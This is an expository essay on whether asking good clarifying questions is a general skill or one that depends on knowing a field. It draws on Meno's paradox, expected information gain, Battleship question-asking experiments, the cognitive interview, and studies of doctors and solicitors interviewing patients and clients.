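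For example, suppose someone wants a whole number, other than 1 and 391, that divides 391 exactly. She knows what she is looking for but not which number it is. She can test candidates by division. If she counts up from 2, she succeeds on the sixteenth attempt, because 17 times 23 is 391. If she knows to try only prime numbers, she succeeds on the seventh. Her extra knowledge shortens the search, but the test is the same in both cases, and she can write the whole procedure down.

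The slave also had a test, since he could tell whether a square's area came to eight square feet. His difficulty was finding a side length that passed it. Fractions would have brought him closer (2.8 feet gives 7.84 and 2.83 feet gives 8.0089), but no fraction gives exactly eight. So a test is enough to know what one is looking for, which is all Simon needs against Polanyi's premise, but finding it also requires a way of generating candidates that will eventually include it.

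Simon's reply defeats the argument from the paradox, though people may still have tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, held that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start from, and that there are no firm rules for verifying a proposed solution. If he was right, scientists often lack a test they could write down, and may rely on tacit knowledge to recognise a solution. Simon and his colleagues disagreed, concluding from their study of a number of historical discoveries that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving applied to science.

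This dispute matters to the charity whose volunteers read questions from a form. A housing lawyer can put most of her skill into the form if she can explain how she tells a useful question from a useless one. But if she relies partly on a sense that something about a tenant's story is odd, the form will leave that out.

### Knowing that there is an answer

The person looking for a divisor of 391 could list some candidates, but people often ask questions when they can't list any. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger held that a person can understand a question without knowing its possible answers. Someone who wonders why a kettle hums shortly before it boils knows what she is asking, even if she can't think of an explanation.

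This helps the newcomer, who can understand the question "How does your agreement say you can leave?" even though he has never heard of a break clause and couldn't list what the agreement might say. The formula for the value of a question does not help him, because it averages over possible answers and he has to supply them.

Willard-Kyle, in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, accepts the common view that people shouldn't inquire into a question when they already know the answer, but argues that they should inquire into it only if they know that it has a true answer. He uses "inquire" to mean wonder about a question, whether or not one asks it aloud.

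His best example is someone who has no idea which of the four inner planets is the largest. It would be odd for her to wonder whether it is Earth or Mars, because for all she knows it is Mercury or Venus. Her question has a true answer, since the largest is Earth, but she had no right to assume that it would, and she should have asked about all four.

Willard-Kyle also points to remarks that sound wrong, such as "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is the party?", and notes that people use questions to show off. A tourist who interrupts a guide to ask whether he means Grover Cleveland's first or second non-consecutive term as president shows everyone that she knows there were two. This would be hard to explain if asking a question required only ignorance, since people don't usually boast about being ignorant.

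He places his requirement between two readings of the *Meno*. On a demanding reading, inquirers must know the answer, or the nature of the thing they are asking about. On an undemanding one, they need to know only enough to have a target. His requirement, that they know the question has an answer, is more than having a target and much less than knowing the answer.

A newcomer can easily break Willard-Kyle's rule. Suppose he has heard that tenants give either one month's notice or two, and asks the tenant, "Is it one month or two?" If her lease has a fixed term and no break clause, neither answer is true. Willard-Kyle grants that such questions can still be useful because the reply may correct the mistake behind them, as a teacher would correct a student who asked why the sun sets in the east. But the tenant knows no more about notice than the newcomer does, and she may well pick two months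 because it sounds more official.

But following the rule doesn't make a question good. The newcomer knows that the tenant has a height and doesn't know what it is, so he can wonder how tall she is without breaking the rule, even though the answer won't improve the letter.

### From whether people can ask to how well they ask

Meno's paradox concerns people who lack what they are looking for, whereas the circularity argument concerns a newcomer who lacks the field knowledge needed to tell which case facts to look for. The newcomer and the lawyer both lack the case facts, and nobody thinks this prevents the lawyer from asking. The circularity argument also has no counterpart to the paradox's claim that people can't inquire into what they already know. The lawyer knows housing law and still has to ask about the lease.

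The paradox also concludes that inquiry is impossible, so a single successful inquiry refutes it. The circularity argument makes a weaker claim that allows for luck, so one good question from a newcomer wouldn't refute it. To test it, we would have to find out how often newcomers ask questions that improve the result, compared with experts.

Ebrey's reading brings the two arguments closer together. On his reading, Meno accepts that someone might stumble on the right definition and asks whether there is a better way to find it. The circularity argument raises nearly the same issue about questions. But Ebrey's Meno is stuck because Socrates won't let him use anything he learns about virtue before he has the definition. The newcomer to housing law is under no such rule and can use whatever facts about leases he picks up.

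Fine's reply therefore applies in part to clarifying questions. If true beliefs short of knowledge are enough for inquiry, then people without expertise can ask questions, and some of their questions can be good for reasons other than luck. Her reply leaves open how many true beliefs they need, and which ones. The slave's beliefs about squares were enough for him to reject a wrong answer but did not lead him to the diagonal.

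Suppose the newcomer can think of twenty questions to ask the tenant, two of them matter, and she will answer only four. If he picks four at random, his chance of asking at least one that matters is about 37%. Now suppose he knows only that the written agreement is important, and this narrows the twenty to eight that still include the two. His chance rises to about 79%. He is still no expert and can't say which two questions matter, but one vague belief has more than doubled his chance of asking at least one of them. If his belief had instead narrowed the list to eight questions about the boiler, none of which matter, he would have had no chance.

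Simon's reply is harder to apply to clarifying questions, because his test may require field knowledge. Anyone who can divide can check a divisor of 391, but to check a question before asking it, the newcomer needs the model of the field from step 2 of the circularity argument. He could instead ask the question and see whether the answer helps, but he would have to recognise a helpful answer, and each failed question would use up some of the tenant's patience, whereas a failed division takes only a few seconds.

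Sometimes the person a newcomer is helping can tell whether an answer is right. A hotel guest knows whether he feels like Italian food, and the tenant can judge a draft's tone, though not whether its notice period is correct. Where the other person can judge, the newcomer can find out whether he is getting closer by asking questions and offering drafts, without knowing much about the field.

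## The case for a general skill of asking

People who think asking is a general skill believe that the same method of choosing questions works in any field, just as showing someone a draft and watching their reaction works for both a wedding speech and a letter to a landlord. The asker considers what might be true and how likely each possibility is, works out how the answers to a question would change those estimates, and asks the question that should help most. On this view, a housing lawyer and a hotel concierge use the same method but ask different questions because they know different things.

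This gives generalists an answer to McPeck, who saw no reason to believe that one ability lies behind good questions in different subjects. It also suggests a different explanation for the concierge's questions. She would ask about food first on the Strip and budget first in some other towns, but she would be following the same rule everywhere. A stranger who knew the rule would need only a good restaurant guide to work out what to ask.

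### Expected information gain

Under one version of the rule, the asker chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain, or average reduction in uncertainty. Suppose the newcomer to housing law thinks the tenant is equally likely to want any of eight letters. The letter could be friendly or formal, go to the landlord or the letting agent, and be sent by email or by post.

He first measures his uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

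$$H=-\sum_{h}p(h)\log_2 p(h)$$

Here $h$ is one of the possibilities and $p(h)$ is its probability. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. For $n$ equally likely possibilities, the formula reduces to $\log_2 n$, so eight letters give 3 bits.

For each answer he might hear, he then crosses out the letters it rules out and measures his uncertainty again. Finally he averages the reductions, giving more weight to the likelier answers:

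$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=\sum_{a}P(a)\,\bigl[H-H_a\bigr]$$

$H_a$ is the uncertainty that remains after answer $a$. If he asks "Friendly or formal?", either answer leaves four letters, or 2 bits, so the question gains 1 bit whatever she says. Suppose he instead asks, "Do you want a formal letter to the agent, sent by post?" A yes would settle everything and gain 3 bits, but he has only one chance in eight of hearing it. A no leaves seven letters, or about 2.81 bits, and gains only 0.19. The average is

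$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 3+\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.19\approx 0.54$$

A question that separated two letters from the other six would yield about 0.81 bits. He can identify the right letter in three questions by halving the list each time. Testing one letter at a time would take 4.4 questions on average and sometimes seven.

This arithmetic would give the same results for eight diseases or eight boiler faults as it does for letters, which is the best reason to think the method is general.

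Unlike the value of a question, expected information gain counts every reduction in uncertainty, including those that change no decision. For example, the tenant who is right about her lease only 60% of the time gives the lawyer about 0.02 bits of information, but no reason to send a different letter. This difference doesn't weaken the case for a general skill, because the value of a question, like expected information gain, is calculated the same way in every field.

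### Inventing questions and recognising them

Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, tested whether people follow such rules when they can ask almost anything. They used a version of Battleship in which three ships, each two to four tiles long, are hidden on a grid of 36 tiles. The ships can be arranged in 1.6 million ways. If all were equally likely, finding the right arrangement would take about 21 yes-or-no questions, even if each question halved the remaining possibilities.

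In the first experiment, 40 people saw 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. Each question had to be answerable with a single piece of information, such as a number or one coordinate. Nobody received any answers. The researchers dropped questions that broke the rules or were too hard to model, which left 605. They turned each into a small computer program that worked out the answer for any board, and used these programs to calculate each question's expected information gain.

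Only 3% of the players' questions asked for something the board already showed. When the researchers shuffled the questions among the boards, the average information gain fell in all 100 shuffles, so people were fitting their questions to the board in front of them. Players also asked more inventive questions than what was under a particular tile, and these gained 1.26 bits on average, compared with 0.75 for the single-tile questions.

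The most common question was "How many tiles is the ship?", with a colour filled in. People asked it 185 times, and asked 71 times whether a ship had one particular length. This preference makes sense because, if lengths of two, three and four are equally likely, asking for the length gains 1.58 bits, while asking "Is it three?" gains 0.92. The newcomer would likewise learn more by asking how much notice the agreement requires than by asking whether it requires two months.

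But people rarely asked the best available question. Across the boards, the average correlation between how often people asked a question and its expected information gain was only 0.16. One of the cleverest questions asked for the location of the top left part of a ship, which can also reveal something about the ship's size and direction. Four players thought of this question on one board, and the researchers say they hadn't considered it.

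People were much better at recognising good questions than at coming up with them. In the second experiment, 45 new participants ranked six of the earlier questions for each board. Their average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with expected information gain. For the same six questions, the correlation with how often the first group had come up with them was −0.04. A third experiment, in which 41 people received an answer and could earn money by filling in the board correctly, gave a similar correlation of 0.87. In both ranking experiments, most people's choices fitted a measure of how many mistakes the answer would prevent better than they fitted information gain, so they seem to have cared about what they would do with the answer.

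These high correlations overstate how well an individual player ranks questions, because averaging over 40 or so people removes most individual mistakes. The researchers also chose six questions that differed widely in quality and popularity, which made them easier to rank. Still, the contrast with the first experiment is large. Rothe and colleagues suggest that inventing a question means searching an effectively endless set, and that people stop when they find one that is good enough.

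The players all knew the rules, so they understood the whole of a small field, yet they still missed the best questions. This matters for the circularity argument because it shows that knowing a field isn't enough to ask good questions about it. Something else makes a difference, and it could be a general questioning skill, though the result doesn't show that people have much of one. The result also suggests a simple aid. A volunteer who would never have thought of the right question might pick it from a list of six, provided that they understand the situation as well as these players understood the board.

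An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017), describes a computer model that generates questions by combining smaller parts. Some parts are specific to Battleship, such as the size of a ship or the colour of a tile. Others are general operations from logic and arithmetic. The model could combine these into well-formed expressions that had nothing to do with the board, so the researchers added a feature that marked whether an expression referred to the board. The method of combining parts may be general, but someone has to supply the parts specific to Battleship, and the researchers acknowledge in the later paper that the approach still needs engineering for each domain.

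### Teaching people to ask

If asking is a general skill that people can improve, training should help with material it didn't cover. The educational psychologist Alison King taught students to use generic question stems, unfinished questions such as "How are … and … alike?" and "What would happen if …?" Students fill the gaps with content from a lesson or text and then try to answer. The same stems fit a chapter on volcanoes and one on the French Revolution. In *Converging Findings on Classroom Instruction*, Rosenshine recommends teaching cognitive strategies with such aids, which he calls procedural prompts, and showing students how to use them.

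*Teaching Students to Generate Questions* (Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman, 1996) reviews studies in which students learned to ask questions about what they read. Each study ended with a comprehension test on new material. The review reports effect sizes, calculated as the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Type of test | Median effect size | Where an average trained student would rank among untrained students |
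|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 0.36 | 64th percentile |
| Made by the experimenters | 0.86 | 81st percentile |

The difference between the two kinds of test suggests that much of the benefit is limited to skills close to what the students practised. A researcher who teaches children to ask about the main idea of a passage is likely to write a test on main ideas. Standardised tests also depend on vocabulary and background knowledge, which a short course in asking questions will hardly change. Some of the gap may instead come from differences in students or teaching between the studies that used each kind of test. For estimating what carries over to a new situation, 0.36 is the safer figure, and it is still a respectable gain from a method that teaches no subject matter.

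Tricot and Sweller failed to find evidence of a general strategy that helps on very different tasks, and they would probably not accept this as such evidence. The passages could be about anything, but the task was always to understand a text. The tests also measured comprehension rather than the quality of the students' questions. And the students asked themselves questions about a page that usually contained the answers, whereas a volunteer interviewing a tenant has to get the facts from someone else and then decide what to do.

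The stems might help the volunteer a little. "What would happen if …?" at least turns his attention from the tone of the letter to its consequences, and he might ask, "What would happen if you moved out next month?" The tenant may then remember that she signed for a year. A better question would be "What would happen if you moved out before the fixed term ended?", but to write that he has to know that leases can have fixed terms.

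### Leaving the choice to the respondent

An asker who can't tell what is relevant can ask an open question and let the other person decide, as a doctor does by asking, "Is there something else?" The patient knows what is bothering them, so the doctor doesn't have to guess.

The cognitive interview applies this idea to witnesses. According to *The effect of response modality on witness statements when using the self-administered interview*, interviewers using the original version aided witnesses' memory by asking them to report everything, mentally put themselves back in the situation, recount the events in a different order, and describe them from another perspective. A later version added advice on the social side of the conversation. Police forces use the method widely.

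*The cognitive interview*, a meta-analysis from 1999, combined 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Witnesses recalled many more correct details in a cognitive interview than in a comparison interview (effect size 0.87). They also gave more incorrect details, but that effect was much smaller (0.28). A later review with the same main title, by Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), covered 65 experiments.

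An interviewer can do all this without knowing much about burglary, because the witness was there. The method does rely on knowledge of how memory works, but psychologists have already built that knowledge into the instructions, and people remember burglaries and traffic accidents in much the same way.

Interviewers still differ in how well they do. In *It Takes Two*, a study that paired interviewers and witnesses in different combinations, the interviewer mattered about as much as the witness. Differences between interviewers accounted for about 27% of the variation in correct details, and differences between witnesses accounted for about 25%. The event the witness had seen made almost no difference. However, all the witnesses had watched videos of crimes, so we don't know whether the best interviewers would also do well with patients or software clients.

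Doctors can make an open invitation in one sentence, and the exact words may matter. Heritage, Robinson, Elliott and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, studied 20 family physicians and 224 patients in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. Patients listed their concerns before the visit. Each physician saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the physicians to ask later patients, after they had described their main problem, either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything".

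*Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the trial, reports that in the usual visits, 37% of patients who came with more than one concern left with a nontrivial concern unaddressed. Physicians had asked fewer than 5% of these patients whether they had other concerns. The "something" question eliminated 78% of the unmet concerns, which would bring the 37% down to about 8%. The improvement with "anything" was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither question made visits longer.

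Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes when the question used "something" and 53% when it used "anything". This is because "any" usually goes with a negative. People say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain", so a question with "any" suggests that the doctor expects a no. AHRQ notes that medical textbooks recommend "anything".

In a later British study, *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues recruited 21 general practitioners and 320 patients. Some doctors asked, "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", some asked about "some other concerns", and the rest consulted as usual. Here the choice of word seemed to have no effect on how many concerns patients raised. But only 9 of the 252 patients with complete records left without raising everything they had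 planned to, so there was little room for either question to help. In the usual consultations, about half of the patients raised further concerns without being asked. "Are there some other concerns?" also sounds stranger than "Is there something else?" The study was a trial run that reported only descriptive statistics, and Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early may matter more than the choice of word. The effect of one word is therefore uncertain, but doctors can easily learn to ask the question.

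A receptionist could ask either question, but neither led the American patients to raise more concerns that weren't already on their lists. The patients told the doctor what they had come to say. If the newcomer asks whether there is something else, the tenant may mention the deposit or the broken boiler. She won't mention the fixed term unless she suspects it is related to her letter.

The instruction to report everything goes further, because the people answering are not supposed to judge what is relevant. If the newcomer asks the tenant to tell him everything about the tenancy, she may mention in passing that she signed for a year. He would then need field knowledge to notice that this matters more than the boiler, though he didn't need it to ask the question.

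A question about a specific topic can bring out information that an open invitation misses. In *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form for GP consultations*, patients found it easier to raise low mood and other difficult subjects because a form had asked about them. One patient with lupus worried that the pain in her side came from her liver, but she had hesitated to say so in case she seemed to be telling the doctor what the doctor should already know. She had the relevant fact and suspected that it mattered, but she still needed someone to ask her about it.

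*The SOS-SAH questionnaire in clinical practice* describes a form for people recovering from a type of bleeding around the brain. Clinicians said it reminded them of "invisible complaints" patients might have and helped them get to the main problems sooner. Some warned that a low score might lead them to skip a topic that mattered to the patient. Inviting patients to raise anything else at the end of the visit would guard against that. But as with the housing lawyer's form for volunteers, somebody who knew the field had to write the questions.

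### Where the possibilities come from

Sceptics can accept the arithmetic of expected information gain and still object that it measures only how well a question separates the possibilities the asker has already thought of. The newcomer with eight letters in mind asks three questions that each gain a full bit, and no other series of yes-or-no questions would do better on average. He is now certain that the tenant wants a friendly letter to her landlord, sent by email, but the one he writes gives a month's notice when her lease requires two.

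He would have gained nothing by asking about the notice period, but the lawyer, who had both possibilities in mind, would have gained 0.88 bits of information from a reliable answer.

The Battleship players didn't have this problem because Rothe and colleagues taught them the game first. Before asking any questions, players were given detailed instructions, a quiz and five practice games, and a panel beside the board kept the ships' possible sizes and colours in view. The researchers wanted everyone to be uncertain about the same things. That was a sensible way to study how people choose among questions, but the experiments can't show how people ask about a game whose rules they don't know. A player who believed every ship was three tiles long would see no point in asking "How many tiles is the blue ship?", the kind of question that real players asked most often.

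Generalists can reply that an asker can also fill gaps in the hypothesis space by asking. Someone who doesn't know Battleship can ask for the rules, and the newcomer can ask how tenancies end. This works if he asks someone who knows. The tenant can tell him what her agreement says, but she is a poor source on how the law applies to it.

Perkins and Salomon argued in *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989) that both sides in the long dispute over general thinking skills had oversimplified. They proposed that general strategies and specialised knowledge work together. In *Teaching Transfer* (1988), they described someone who can drive a car and rents a small truck to move house. The truck feels both unfamiliar and familiar, and the driver gets through the city with growing confidence while hoping not to have to parallel-park.

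A clarifying question can draw on both a general strategy and domain knowledge. Rothe and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks whether a patient has travelled abroad in the past 21 days, since a no could rule out a large number of exotic diseases. Looking for an answer that would rule out many possibilities at once is a general strategy, and a newcomer could learn it quickly. But to apply it here, he would also have to know that travel separates one group of diseases from another, and that three weeks is far enough back to ask about. A doctor who had the medical knowledge but not the strategy might ask about the exotic diseases one at a time.

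*Thinking Skills*, a later defence of general skills, also concedes that people need knowledge of a field to apply them. It argues that general skills need not be weak, and that some involve a good deal of knowledge that belongs to no particular field. The cognitive interview fits this description well, since it depends on detailed knowledge of how people remember.

If general strategies and field knowledge work together, a simple comparison between novices and experts will be hard to interpret. An experienced doctor knows more medicine than a first-year student and has also questioned thousands more patients. If the doctor asks better questions, the reason could be the medical knowledge, the practice at questioning, or both.

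## How novices and experts question in medicine and law

If experienced doctors ask good questions mainly because they have had practice, they should keep most of their advantage over students when a patient's illness falls outside their specialty. They should lose much of it if their questions depend mainly on medical knowledge. Their questions may also be no better than students' questions, and they may instead learn more from the answers.

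Doctors depend heavily on the history, the account of an illness they get by questioning the patient. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites two estimates of how often doctors have the right diagnosis after taking one. In a study of 80 outpatients, doctors who had read the referral letter and taken a history already had the right diagnosis in 82% of cases. In a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms, doctors had the right diagnosis in 41% of cases after the history, and a physical examination didn't raise that figure.

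### Guessing early and then checking

In the 1970s, the psychologist Arthur Elstein and his colleagues Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka studied how expert doctors reason. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, researchers of that period hoped to find a method that medical schools could teach. They watched physicians and students interview standardised patients, people trained to play someone with a particular illness, and asked the interviewers to think aloud. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses almost at once and asked further questions to confirm or reject them, rather than collecting all the facts before interpreting them.

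*Problem Representation and Hypothesis Generation in Diagnostic Reasoning* (Joseph and Patel, 1987) quotes an explanation of how hypotheses help doctors make a diagnosis, from a 1978 book by Elstein and his colleagues. A doctor who has only the open problem "What is the patient's illness?" can't tell what to ask next or when to stop. Hypotheses turn it into a few closed problems, such as whether the illness is X or Y, which are much easier to solve. They also save the doctor from having to remember dozens of unconnected facts.

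Forming and testing hypotheses looked like the general method that the researchers wanted. But medical students used it too, and the experts differed from them in the quality of their hypotheses. The newcomer to housing law also used it when he asked questions to choose among his eight letters, none of which allowed for the notice period. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* reports that researchers soon concluded that the method is of little use to a doctor without accurate and well-organised medical knowledge.

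They also found that a doctor's success on one case poorly predicted the same doctor's success on another, which medical educators call content specificity. This counts against the view that a general skill explains most of the difference between good and bad diagnosticians, because a doctor with that skill should do well with both chest pain and anaemia. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who complained in 1985 that her fellow evaluators were still pursuing the "chimera" of a generalised ability after many studies had failed to find one.

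McGuire's conclusion is stronger than the finding supports. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that doctors' scores on any two cases have a correlation of only 0.2. By the standard formula for combining test items, average scores over 16 cases would then have a correlation of 0.8 with average scores over another 16:

$$\frac{16\times 0.2}{1+15\times 0.2}=0.8$$

Some doctors would then be reliably better than others, although a single case would hardly show it. We can't tell from the formula why they were better. They might ask better questions in general or have read more widely, and diagnosis scores mix the two.

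McGuire also doubted that doctors were testing hypotheses at all. She argued that a doctor who thinks of a diagnosis moments after the patient sits down is probably matching a pattern. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, a review of the research, reconciles the two accounts. Clinicians recognise easy cases and test hypotheses in difficult ones, and the same case may be easy for one clinician and difficult for another. An expert who recognises a rash may therefore ask almost nothing, and a researcher who compared her questions with a student's would find the student more thorough.

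### One chest pain, two histories

Suppose a man of 60 comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A medical student takes his history by asking questions from a memorised list. The man says the pain is in the middle of his chest, started at nine that morning, feels sharp, goes through to his back and is an eight out of ten. The student writes this down and asks about his family.

An experienced emergency doctor also asks where the pain is and whether it spreads. When she hears that it goes through to his back, she starts to worry about a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, as well as a heart attack. She asks whether the pain was at its worst in the first few seconds or built up over several minutes, since pain from a tear more often begins at full strength. She also asks whether the pain has moved, whether he fainted, and whether either arm feels weak or numb. She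 will want a scan before she gives him blood-thinning drugs, which help with a heart attack but can be disastrous if the aorta has torn.

Her later questions are better than the student's in the decision-theory sense, because their answers could change the treatment. But she was alerted by the pain in the back, which both of them learned about by asking the same question. The student noted the pain but did nothing with the information.

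Medical educators usually divide history-taking into what to ask and how to ask it, as *Impact of Using a 3D Visual Metaphor Serious Game to Teach History-Taking* does. That division leaves out interpreting the answers. Auclair (2007) tested this skill separately in *Problem formulation by medical students* by giving 32 third-year students the facts of a complex case of endocarditis, an infection inside the heart. Only 12 made the right diagnosis, and they tended to be the students who connected the facts and summarized them in more abstract medical terms. Almost all the others could only repeat the facts. Since they already had the information they needed, asking better questions would not have helped them.

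### Specialists outside their specialty

Joseph and Patel compared doctors from different specialties with similar amounts of practice, to separate knowledge from practice. They recruited nine senior physicians at McGill University in Montreal, each with five to ten years in their field. Four were endocrinologists, who treat disorders of the glands, and five were cardiologists.

All nine physicians worked on the case of a 63-year-old woman whose daughter had brought her to the emergency room, drowsy and short of breath. She had been tired for a long time, was constipated, and had gained 30 pounds despite losing her appetite. The full diagnosis had three parts: she had an underactive thyroid, the cause was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the gland, and she was close to a coma because another doctor had given her an iodide mixture for her throat. A computer showed the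 case in 25 segments of a sentence or two, and the physicians explained how they interpreted each one after reading it.

The endocrinologists had identified all three parts of the diagnosis by about the seventh segment. On average, the cardiologists identified the underactive thyroid one segment later than the endocrinologists, the approaching coma two segments later, and Hashimoto's disease four segments later. Once they had the full diagnosis, the endocrinologists proposed very little that was new and spent the rest of the case confirming it, while the cardiologists kept producing new hypotheses to the end.

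*Domain Knowledge and Hypothesis Generation in Diagnostic Reasoning* (Joseph and Patel, 1990), the journal version of the study, adds that the two groups did not differ significantly in which facts they picked out as relevant. The cardiologists had trouble because they could not rule out alternative diagnoses. For example, after the third segment, one was considering depression as well as a glandular problem.

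In their earlier paper, Joseph and Patel concluded that knowledge of a specialty matters more for evaluating hypotheses than for coming up with them, which might depend on general problem-solving skill. With only nine people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for this. A simpler explanation for why both groups thought of the thyroid is that cardiologists also learn about it in medical school. The comparison is like one between a housing lawyer and an employment lawyer, who would know at least a little about leases. It doesn't show how someone with no medical training would have done.

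Nobody in the study asked a question, because the computer supplied every fact in a fixed order, but we can reasonably guess what the cardiologists would have asked. Tiredness, loss of appetite and constipation can all accompany depression, so more questions about them would not have ruled out either depression or an underactive thyroid. Asking whether the patient felt cold when nobody else did would have been more useful, since that is typical of an underactive thyroid. A doctor who can't tell which facts would rule out an alternative would find it hard to choose such a question. This supports, though only by inference, step 2 of the circularity argument, that choosing a good question requires a model of the field. Joseph and Patel proposed a follow-up in which physicians could request any information, in any order.

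### Solicitors meeting new clients

In *The Value of Experience in Legal Competence* (2000), Avrom Sherr, a professor of legal education, analysed videotapes of 143 real first interviews between solicitors in England and new clients. About a quarter of the lawyers were trainees, and the most senior had been qualified for between 11 and 20 years. Most of the lawyers worked in high-street firms that handled many family and criminal cases, and five of the interviews concerned housing. Few of the lawyers had been trained in interviewing. The rest had watched a colleague do it or had simply started.

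An experienced trainer of legal interviewers, who did not know what the study was testing, watched the tapes and rated each interview from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The trainer rated 13 tasks (such as opening the interview and questioning the client about the facts), 19 techniques, and the quality of 12 kinds of information that came out. Ratings hardly rose with solicitors' years since qualification, though they should have if solicitors improved with practice. The correlation was 0.12 for tasks and 0.06 for techniques, and neither was statistically significant.

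Sherr then compared trainees with qualified solicitors, and solicitors qualified for 2 to 5 years with those qualified for 11 to 20. These are some of the ratings for information:

| Mean rating, 1 to 7 | Trainee | Qualified | 2–5 years | 11–20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of legal problem | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Events | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| What the client wants | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
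| Other people involved | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Witnesses | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Only one of the 24 comparisons of information was significant. The most senior solicitors were better at placing the client's problem in a legal category (p = 0.002), and this result remains significant after a strict correction for testing 12 kinds of information. They also tended to get a better account of events, but that difference fell just short of significance.

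Qualified solicitors scored higher than trainees at opening the interview, averaging 3.9 against 1.8, and were better at summing up the facts and checking them with the client. They also used less legal jargon. On factual questioning, the rating most relevant to clarifying questions, they scored 4.9 and the trainees 4.3. Sherr reports this difference as not significant, with a t statistic of 1.4. That implies a standard error of about 0.43, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2 points in the trainees' favour to 1.4 points in the solicitors' favour, which would be a large gap on a seven-point scale. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic benefit of experience than against a smaller but still useful one.

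The solicitors thought that experience had helped. Qualified solicitors gave themselves 5.4 for how well they had spoken to the client, and trainees gave themselves 4.3, but clients rated the two groups almost equally, at 6.8 and 6.7. One reader of Sherr's article suggested to him that solicitors keep making the same mistakes as they gain experience, but become more confident. The clients' ratings are a weak test, however, because almost everyone received close to full marks. Clients can also judge whether a solicitor was kind, but can seldom tell whether the solicitor forgot to ask about something like a break clause.

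The trainer could judge that better but had a similar difficulty. If a solicitor doesn't ask whether anyone else signed the lease, and the client doesn't mention it, the tape won't show whether anyone did. A knowledgeable viewer may notice the missing question but can't know whether it would have mattered. Each solicitor also saw different clients, and senior solicitors may have had the harder ones.

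The trainees in this study knew some law, and even the least experienced of the junior lawyers Sherr asked had been interviewing alone for eight months. So he tested what further experience adds to legal training, and we can learn little from his results about people without that training. They do show that years of interviewing didn't produce much general questioning skill. Three-quarters of the interviews scored below average for asking whether there was any other business, and about 85% of the solicitors never asked, much like the American doctors in the "something else" trial. The clearest gain from long experience was in sorting problems into legal types, which depends on knowing the field.

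Sherr contrasts these results with the much larger effects of direct training in interviewing, citing his doctoral thesis, *Competence and Skill Acquisition in Lawyer Client Interviewing* (1991). A housing charity might therefore get more from a trained volunteer than its manager expects, at least in the parts of an interview where the solicitors were weakest.

### How legal rules direct the questions

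The legal type a lawyer assigns to a problem determines what she asks next. Once she sees the tenant's request as an attempt to leave a fixed term early, she can take her questions from the relevant rule, because each condition in it is a fact that somebody has to establish. If the break clause requires two months' written notice and no unpaid rent, she has to ask about the rent. The legal scholar Darryl Brown argues that the rules lawyers have in mind affect which facts they look for and find, and that how they interpret those facts in turn affects what they take a broadly worded rule to mean.

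This can also narrow a lawyer's view. A lawyer who has decided that the tenant has a notice problem may never ask why she wants to leave. If she wants to leave because the landlord refuses to treat mould, she might prefer to stay and have it fixed. The newcomer, who has no legal category to put her in, could easily ask her why.

Law schools have given little attention to this part of the work. *Lawyering in the State of Nature* criticises them for still teaching mainly from the decisions of appeal courts, although many practising lawyers spend their time organising the raw facts of a new matter. By the time a case reaches an appeal court, someone else has usually settled the facts, so students who learn from these cases get no practice in asking for them. Scholars such as Blasi (1995), in *What Lawyers Know*, have applied cognitive science to lawyers' expertise. But Abner, who reviewed the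 subject for people who draft legislation, found so little research on expert lawyers that she could only speculate about whether general theories of expertise apply to them.

For *Thinking Like an Expert Lawyer* (2015), MacMillan gave 20 Australian specialists in competition law brief accounts of real company mergers and had them think aloud as they assessed the legal risk in limited time. The specialists had 5 to 35 years of experience, and all of them knew the technical law. He sorted them into apprentices, journeymen, experts and masters. The apprentices searched laboriously for the relevant issues. The journeymen reasoned superficially, guessed and answered too soon. The experts spotted the main issues quickly and often refused to give a firm opinion on so little information. The masters also spotted the main issues quickly, relied heavily on intuition and got the analysis right.

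A specialist who refuses to give an opinion has noticed that something is missing, which is the first of the four tasks in clarification. In MacMillan's study, knowing the rules wasn't enough for this, since the journeymen knew them and guessed anyway. It also didn't increase steadily with skill, since the masters were more willing than the experts to commit themselves, perhaps because they needed fewer further facts. But MacMillan ranked the participants partly by the quality of their reasoning and their errors, so some of the differences between his groups may reflect how he formed them.

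### Questions that experts write for others

In many fields, people without expertise already ask experts' questions. A call-taker on an emergency line reads from a script that medical specialists wrote. Court websites offer guided interviews, which ask people without lawyers one question at a time and use the answers to fill in a form. Medical teachers draw branching diagrams that follow the way expert clinicians divide up a problem. *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies* calls these diagrams schemes. At each fork, the student uses a test to rule out some causes and choose a branch.

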